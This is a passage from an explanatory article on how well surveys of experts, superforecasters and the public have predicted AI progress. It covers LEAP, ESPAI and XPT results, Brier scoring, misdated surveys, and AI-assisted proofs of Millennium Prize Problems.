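The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism about vote shares and changed the wording by 2 December 2025, about three weeks after publication. The paper now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). But an automatically generated summary in the comments below that post still states that experts give "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress, and copies of the original paper still circulate.

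Karger thought that the error didn't much affect the paper's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest. The 23% had supported the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, but other answers support it too. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by 2030, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years. Still, only a handful of LEAP's first 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the one behind the 23% was the most likely to be quoted.

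As a remedy, titotal proposed asking people for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, how they expect the panel to vote. The first answer shows what they believe, and the second can be scored. LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a partial fix because respondents give a probability, but that probability is still about the panel's vote.

### What superforecasters expected of AI forecasters

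Another dispute began with a shortened summary. On 23 February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a LEAP survey that included a question about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In a blog post about the results, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Their median answer was that AI would beat the superforecasters' 2024 score by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

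Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word. Many of the people who gave early dates had also explained why an AI win on this test would mean little. The human score came from a single round in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where fast access to data helps more than judgement. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, and with enough attempts one could beat the human score by luck.

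The full LEAP report, as Good Judgment quotes it, supports part of this complaint. The blog post left out a passage about these doubts that appears in the report's main summary. But the passage attributes the doubts to forecasters in general, and the blog post did mention that people disagree about how much the achievement would matter. Good Judgment also doesn't dispute the dates, which show that superforecasters expected AI to pass this test sooner than the other groups did.

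The blog post overgeneralized from one test to "automated forecasting progress" as a whole. A person can expect AI to win on ForecastBench in 2028 because they think the test is flawed. The superforecasters did not all agree about that, though. Good Judgment quotes one who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, and its own summary is open to a similar objection. It described superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on one group of questions, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59. If lower scores are better, as the comparison implies, Good Judgment chose the larger of two correct figures. The gap is almost 50% of the superforecasters' score but only about a third of the AI's.

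### Old answers with new dates

A forecast's publication date can also mislead readers. AI Impacts collected the 2023 ESPAI answers in October of that year, and Grace and colleagues released them as a preprint in January 2024. The journal received the paper in May 2025 and published it in October 2025, after AI Impacts had already run the 2024 round. The journal paper's abstract opens with the month of the survey, but academic citations normally give only the year of publication, and "2025" makes the answers look two years newer than they are.

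Müller and Bostrom's survey is a more extreme case. It was conducted in 2012 and 2013, but the paper appeared on the preprint site arXiv in August 2025, so a reader who finds it there could easily mistake it for a recent study.

Misdating a survey changes how far away its forecast appears to be. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040, which was then about 27 years away. A reader who thinks they answered in 2025 sees a 15-year forecast, which makes experts from before the deep learning boom seem almost as bullish as today's.

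If a report quotes a waiting time instead of a date, the error is in the opposite direction. The 2023 respondents put HLMI 24 years away, in 2047, but a reader who counts from the journal's publication date would get 2049. Anyone quoting a survey can avoid both mistakes by giving the month in which people answered it.

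## How past survey forecasts have fared

In August and September 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped to solve two more. This doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

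Under the Brier score, the penalty for a forecast of 20% is

- (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the event happens
- 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't

Someone who knows nothing and says 50% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% averages a penalty of 0.16 and does better in the long run. But on the roughly one question in five where the event happens, the person who knows nothing will score much better.

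We therefore learn only a little about whom to trust from a single outcome. Suppose Anna says 20% and Ben says 60%, and we think they are equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the odds in Ben's favour rise from even to three to one, because he gave it three times the probability. We would learn far more from ten questions. If ten unrelated events each have a 20% chance, six or more of them will happen less than 1% of the time, so a forecaster who gave each event 20% and saw six happen was almost certainly too low.

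With enough questions, a Brier score also rewards two separate skills, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen. They have good resolution if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

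Questions about AI are usually related, though. If AI advances faster than people expect, their forecasts for mathematics, coding and exams will all be too low, so five misses may reflect little more than one mistake about the pace of progress.

### The 2022 tournament after three years

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from its 2022 tournament, the XPT, on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by then. The questions covered energy, weapons and AI. Forecasters had predicted AI scores on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025.

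| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. The misses may share one cause, so multiplying the probabilities together would be unfair. But the chance of all four results can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. That is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little of AI, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

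Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which helps their accuracy only when the field does advance quickly.

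The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. The median of many participants' forecasts was also considerably more accurate than a single participant's forecast.

However, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions partly explains this. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is a good forecast for both. It is a very poor forecast for a test on which AI models are about to start scoring highly. If the institute had asked only about AI tests, the no-change rule would have done badly, and experts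 would have looked more accurate than superforecasters.

### A one-year test of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The AI Digest recruited most respondents through its newsletter and X posts, and they were not a sample of AI professionals or a panel of proven forecasters. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in ESPAI did.

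| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
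| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Respondents were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, so they had no consistent bias. The close match on FrontierMath was partly luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final result before that news and around 10% above it afterward, so the errors partly cancelled out.

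People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better than people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were among the people most bullish on AI. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, far short of the outcome. Most of the error arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in one year, which hardly anyone foresaw.

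Survey respondents overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. Some expected worries about jobs and safety to make AI a major national concern within the year, but the share of Americans who ranked technology as the top concern barely moved.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, no better than answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the weapons question, because many respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expert training. OpenAI removed a fourth category,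 persuasion, from its framework, so nobody can score the 40% that respondents gave it.

For the seven questions in the table, some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should have contained it. The actual share was between 70% and 87% for each benchmark but only 58% for revenue, so respondents were roughly calibrated on benchmark scores and overconfident about revenue.

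Respondents had an easier task because about half the survey was about benchmarks related to AI research, most of which had recent scores to extrapolate from, and because the forecasts covered only about a year. Epoch AI suggests that people predicted AI's effects in the world less accurately partly because they had less good data.

### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's experts were much too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in November and December 2025 expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems from the third quarter of 2025. That result already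 counts toward LEAP's question, so the final answer can't be lower than 33%.

A forecast for five years ahead had come true within weeks, but the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts had in effect predicted two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. With so few problems, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score is about 24 points.

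Even so, the experts were wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of recent AI forecasts by a member of LEAP's panel, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. If that is for the same 15 problems, it means eight correct answers. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much more than the median, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

The other case is METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours.

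AI had passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts' with more than seven months to go. The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend for tasks that models complete half the time. They had therefore not expected a slowdown, but their starting point was soon out of date. At the same pace, 3.1 hours in May would become about 6.7 hours by the end of December. Todd had forecast six hours for that date, and in October he judged that progress was on track to reach it.

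A time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus notes that the widely quoted figure of about 16 hours for Mythos is for tasks it completes only half the time. He adds that METR tests only software development jobs of a day or two, while engineers often oversee projects that last months.

In both LEAP cases experts expected too little progress, but so would almost any forecast already overtaken by events. Early scorecards will make forecasters look more cautious than they are, because underestimates can be identified sooner than overestimates. If people predict a score for 2030 and AI reaches it in 2025, the mistake is clear immediately, but if AI is slower than they predicted, nobody can be sure until the end of 2030. For example, the median LEAP expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027,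 up from about 0.27% at the end of 2024. This may prove far too high, but it can't be counted as a failure until the 2027 data are in.

### Four groups compared

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and the heads of AI companies. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what those leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

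| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, more bullish than most panelists | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

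*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. It describes what its authors considered the single most likely course of events. Their median dates were later because they thought a slower course was more likely than a faster one. Overall, progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's review, but its revenue figure was too low.

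Todd's explanation for his mistakes probably applies to many other people. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly.

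His ranking of the groups deserves less confidence than his finding that most people expected too little progress. He chose the comparisons himself, and his own forecasts were among those he graded. The groups didn't all answer the same questions, and he didn't use a single scoring rule to rank them. Superforecasters were well below experts on the XPT's AI tests but slightly above them on LEAP's time-horizon question. Company leaders are even harder to score because they make many public statements, seldom give probabilities, and never commit in advance to which statements should count. Anyone reviewing their record can therefore pick the successes or the failures.

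### Solving a Millennium Prize Problem

The largest gap between forecast and outcome is in mathematics. ESPAI asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050. In December 2024, the middle estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check every step.

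The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the Riemann proof a day later. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces their joint statement in full. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself.

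AI had therefore contributed decisively to two of the problems more than 20 years before the date forecast in ESPAI. Whether the forecasts have come true depends on their exact terms.

| Source | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | 50% by 2050 | A leading lab could, within a year, build AI that solves one problem from a list "without more input from humans" |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists, and the Clay Institute recognises the solution |
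| Metaculus, question opened in 2024 | 50% by December 2035 | AI working independently solves a problem, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the proof |

ESPAI's condition about human input is the difficult one. In the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack and found a simple setting where it worked, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The Navier–Stokes proof may come closer to meeting the condition. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents found it under the direction of mathematicians at OpenAI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

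A strict judge could therefore rule that AI has not yet reached ESPAI's milestone. But even if labs needed another five years to remove the remaining human guidance, AI would reach it in 2031, and the forecast researchers gave in 2023 would still be 19 years too late.

A 50% chance by 2050 does leave some probability for earlier years. If the combined forecast followed the simplest kind of curve, with the same chance in every year, it implied a probability of success within three years of

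1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%

One event with a 7% chance would prove little, but the two famous proofs were not isolated. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that people have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems with AI since September. The researchers' 2023 forecast for a related task, routinely devising and proving theorems worthy of a top journal without human help, was 2045. With so many results in so short a time, bad luck is no longer a reasonable explanation for dates this late.

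LEAP's question instead counts an AI contribution if a panel of five expert mathematicians would agree that it was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alpöge's account suggests that Claude's part would pass easily. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

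These rules made a yes for 2027 almost impossible from the start, because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, had noticed this and gave a 2% chance, while the median expert gave 10%. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, so the median expert forecast will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, even though AI helped solve two of the problems in that period.

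The 2030 result is still open. It will be a yes only if someone publishes one of the proofs by the end of 2028 and the institute accepts it by the end of 2030. The institute took more than seven years to accept a proof of the only problem on its list that mathematicians had solved before. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute has not yet decided whether Alpöge should get the prize, and its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". If the answer is yes, the median expert's 20% will have a squared error of 0.64, and Mayland's 40% will have one of 0.36. If acceptance takes until 2031, the experts will get the better score.

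A forecast's score doesn't show whether the forecaster expected slow paperwork or weak AI, but LEAP also collects written explanations, which its *Wave 2* (2025) summarises. Many who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, and their reasoning still holds. Others argued that current AI could not produce new mathematical ideas. One specialist wrote that it did not seem able to do such creative work "at all". That argument proved wrong within about a year, regardless of how the forecasts score.

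People who gave high probabilities often relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and gave a timeframe of "a year or year and a half". OpenAI, a rival, solved Navier–Stokes 20 months later. The Clay Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was very far from making any serious contribution to these problems. On this question, a company leader with inside knowledge predicted a date slightly too early, while a leading figure in mathematics was badly wrong, which fits Todd's ranking.

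Forecasters who could update their predictions as news came in did not foresee the Riemann proof either. The 50% date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) came from only 17 people, and the question's terms are strict. But Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that forecasters still expected AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 a week before the proof, even though OpenAI had already announced its Navier–Stokes result and a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

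### What AI can do and what it changes

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low since 2022, but this was not always so. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI survey with what AI had achieved by then, and concluded that the researchers had got the pace "just right" overall. AI could write school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Applying a standard correction for expert caution now assumes that the past few years are typical.

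The record on adoption is mixed. People underestimated how much money AI companies would earn and, by a smaller amount, how much workers would use their products. Todd, however, now thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 could be too high.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Todd agrees that there has been no such effect. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been proved right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's forecast of unemployment.

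Part of the explanation may be that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. The tasks that AI completed reliably inside OpenAI were much shorter than METR's figures suggest. From June to October 2026, their length at 80% success also grew far more slowly than people had projected from METR's chart. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but much real work can't be marked that way. On this evidence, experts who gave low forecasts for benchmarks might have been more accurate if asked about ordinary research work.

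Mathematics is an extreme case of work with checkable answers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that an AI could solve the hardest problems in math and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence about HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, than their fame suggests.

Past forecasts show that researchers misjudged which tasks are hard. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents gave the latest date to solving a famous open problem, three years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They expected AI to be able to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before it could solve the open problem. HLMI requires machines to master every task, and the last may well be a physical job that researchers thought comparatively easy.
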